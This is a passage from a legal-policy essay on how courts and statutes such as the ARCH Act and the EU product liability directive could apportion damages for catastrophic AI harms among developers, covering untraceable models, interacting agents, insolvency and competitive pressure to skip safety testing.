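They could do this by testing different versions of the model. Suppose the finished model brings down a simulated grid in 40 of 100 runs. A's original model never does, and the best alternative to A's model, once given B's training, does so in 10 runs. A adds no grid failures if it is counted first and 30 if it is counted second, for an average of 15. B adds 10 or 40, for an average of 25. Splitting the bill in that ratio would leave A owing $7.5 billion and B $12.5 billion.

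The developers can run these tests if they have kept the old versions and training data. They may still disagree about the comparison. If B could not have found another model to start from, its training alone would have achieved nothing, and each developer would owe $10 billion.

The ARCH Act requires courts to divide damages by causal contribution but gives no formula. A court would consider what each developer added to the model's abilities, how much it shaped the way the model was used, and how close its actions were to the harm. The last factor would usually increase B's share, even if A had supplied most of the dangerous ability. The European directive leaves the division to national law.

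Now suppose a start-up with ten employees did the further training and removed the model's safeguards. It is too small to be a frontier developer, so A owes the whole $20 billion and has no claim against the start-up under the ARCH Act. A might have a claim under ordinary law, but the start-up couldn't pay much. Under the European directive, a business that substantially modifies a product and then sells it counts as a manufacturer. This gives the start-up more reason to be careful than the ARCH Act does, but the ARCH Act does more to ensure that the victims can sue a company with money.

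The ARCH Act also makes a developer that releases a model's weights liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model. It isn't clear whether liability ends then, because releasing weights also puts a developer in the chain of development, and the general rule on the chain has no time limit. If the drafters want liability to end after five years, the Act should state this.

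### A model nobody can trace

The NESS test doesn't help if nobody knows whose model the attackers used, just as it couldn't identify which hunter fired the pellet in *Summers v. Tice*. A court could reverse the burden of proof, as the *Summers* court did for the hunters, but then a developer with a small chance of being the source might owe the full $20 billion.

Market-share liability looks more promising. Suppose A's model accounts for 60% of downloads, B's for 30% and C's for 10%. Their shares would be $12 billion, $6 billion and $2 billion. But AI models are not interchangeable in the way that DES pills were. If, with safeguards removed, A's model succeeds in 5% of simulated attacks, B's in 20% and C's in 10%, B's is the likeliest source despite having half as many downloads as A's. Multiplying downloads by success rates gives these results:

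| Developer | Share of downloads | Success rate | Share of risk | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 30% | $6 billion |
| B | 30% | 20% | 60% | $12 billion |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | $2 billion |

This resembles the division by exposure in the British asbestos cases. It also rewards developers for making safer models. If A had halved its model's success rate, its bill would have been about $3.5 billion instead of $6 billion, whereas halving the rate wouldn't affect a bill based on downloads alone. Anyone can test an open model after a disaster, so the success rates are fairly easy to find. Download counts are less reliable because they miss copies that people pass on, and they don't show which models attackers prefer.

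The ordinary rule on causation gives developers an incentive to release a model's weights, the riskier kind of release, because doing so makes them harder to punish. As Ramakrishnan explains, a developer that keeps a model on its own servers has records that may prove it was the source of the harm, while one that releases the weights probably doesn't. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this incentive worse, because under negligence a jury could at least treat the decision to release the weights as careless. Making developers pay by their share of the risk would remove much of the advantage of releasing weights. A developer with complete records could also prove that nobody had used its model in the attack, just as DES makers could clear themselves in California.

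Neither text includes such a rule. The ARCH Act relieves victims of proving fault but still requires them to identify the model. The directive lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that its defect caused the damage, when the science is too complex to prove either. But the victim still needs a particular product to sue over. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a separate Italian decree, in force since September 2026, under which courts presume causation unless the defendant disproves it. That should help victims, but probably only those who know which system harmed them.

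van der Merwe and colleagues mention an even more basic problem: a victim of theft may never learn that the thief used AI at all.

### Agents from several developers

In the version with interacting agents, three companies use agents to buy and sell electricity. Each agent responds sensibly to prices, but together they produce surges. Suppose investigators rerun the event and the grid fails in 90% of runs with all three agents, 80% with any two and almost never with one. As in the reservoir version, each developer can argue that its own agent made little difference.

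The NESS test handles this case better than the but-for test, but only approximately, because even all three agents together don't always bring down the grid. If a court accepts all three as causes, joint and several liability lets the victims recover in full, and the Shapley value assigns equal shares. The developers' market shares would not reflect how the agents affected one another.

Investigators would need some models and records for the rerun from companies that nobody had sued. Under Germany's new act, courts can order third parties, including software suppliers, to disclose evidence, A&O Shearman reports. But third parties may refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't lead the court to presume that the product was defective.

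Under the European directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how other products might foreseeably affect it. A's agent could therefore be defective even if it works perfectly alone, which gives A a reason to test it with rival agents. The ARCH Act fits less well. Its "chain of development" consists of the developers behind one model, and here there are three chains. Each developer is liable for harm its own model caused, but the Act doesn't make clear whether all three are jointly liable. It also exempts the companies that chose the agents' tasks and spending limits, although their choices may have mattered as much as the models.

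### Nobody left to pay

A's model may still have been a cause, but if no court survives, none of the rules can compensate anyone or give A much reason to take care.

In a less extreme case, the courts survive but the developer is bankrupt. Joint and several liability then helps victims only as much as the other liable parties can pay. If three equally rich developers are all liable, the victims can collect at most three times as much as from one. That is useful after a loss of $100 billion but hardly matters after a loss of $10 trillion. Under the Italian decree, victims can sue the developer's insurer directly, up to whatever the policy covers. The European directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without taxpayers' money.

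Liability can even make matters worse after a first disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that expects a ruinous judgment in a few years. Because it has little left to lose, it may take the risk of releasing a more powerful model quickly, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Should careful developers pay?

The case for strict liability rests largely on how hard it is for victims to prove negligence. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that only a few companies have access to the evidence of carelessness, and that they use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies. The ARCH Act would cancel contracts that make customers cover the developer's liability. These are good reasons to compensate victims without making them prove negligence, even if the developer deserves no blame.

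Weil adds that negligence can't deal with a danger nobody knows how to prevent, since there is no precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. This seems right as a matter of law, but a jury would still have to decide whether the benefits of a new model justified a risk that experts can't agree on.

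Either standard can discourage developers from looking for dangers, because their test results may become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan suggests charging extra damages if a developer failed to investigate and disclose the harm it had caused. He also suggests making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they hadn't hired independent evaluators. Victims' lawyers have more reason to uncover and publicise careless decisions under negligence than under strict liability, because negligence requires them to prove fault.

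The ARCH Act exempts start-ups, university researchers and businesses that build on other companies' models, so small firms have little to fear from it directly. The more serious worry for critics is that large developers would stop releasing the free models that small firms depend on. They might well do so if they had to pay for every foreseeable catastrophe for five years. Whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous the models are, which is a reason to set the Act's thresholds carefully rather than exempt all open models.

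The European directive excludes free and open-source software only if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that gives a model away to attract customers may not qualify for this exclusion.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that broad liability would slow down the whole software industry. It suggests protecting developers that follow recognised safety standards, or letting AI companies and their business customers share risks by contract. A contract works well between a software company and a florist, but an AI disaster can also harm people who never signed one, such as patients in a hospital that loses power. The essay suggests that contracts include terms for compensating outsiders, but accepts that they wouldn't suit catastrophes. It also argues that liability deters catastrophes only weakly, because managers tend to ignore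 such extreme costs.

Even lawyers who see a place for liability think it isn't enough on its own. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Courts may take years to decide a case, most claims settle without setting a precedent, and some harms, such as election interference, don't fit easily into a claim for damages. They still want liability as a backup, partly because an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that building on tort law was the best way to govern AI. He now thinks regulation is urgent because highly dangerous abilities are emerging.

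Politicians still disagree about whether AI needs new liability rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. California came close to passing a liability bill, SB 1047. The laws that California and New York have since passed require developers to adopt safety protocols, but they don't divide a victim's loss among developers.

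### Rivals who only raced

Suppose A planned to test its model for three months but cut the testing to a week because B was about to release a rival model. The skipped tests would have found the fault that caused the blackout. The blackout would not have happened without B's launch, so B is a but-for cause. Yet none of these rules would make B pay.

The ARCH Act covers only developers that worked on the model or an earlier version of it. The European directive covers manufacturers, suppliers of components and others who brought the product to market. If sued for negligence, B could answer that A chose to skip the tests, and that releasing a competing product is normal business. Market-share liability might make B pay if nobody could trace the model, but only because B's own model was a possible source. A Shapley value calculation could include B's launch, but a court would first have to decide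 that B had done something wrong.

This limit makes sense. The family suing OpenAI over a teenager's suicide alleges that the company moved up its launch of GPT-4o to beat Google's Gemini by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Even if that is true, it would be strange to make Google pay damages because it had planned a launch. A court also couldn't easily separate the effect of B's pressure from that of A's own wish for profit.

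But the gap leaves B with no reason to consider how its haste affects A. If the pressure leads every developer to shorten its tests, the victims' case against A may also weaken. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of negligence, so a one-week test looks less careless once everyone else runs one too.

One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions would create some pressure in the other direction. If A caused a catastrophe that it might have prevented by taking a precaution already used by a comparable developer, A would owe extra damages and its directors could be personally liable. B's decision to keep testing for three months would then give A a reason to do the same. This works only if at least one developer keeps the longer tests, whereas a regulator could require them of every developer.
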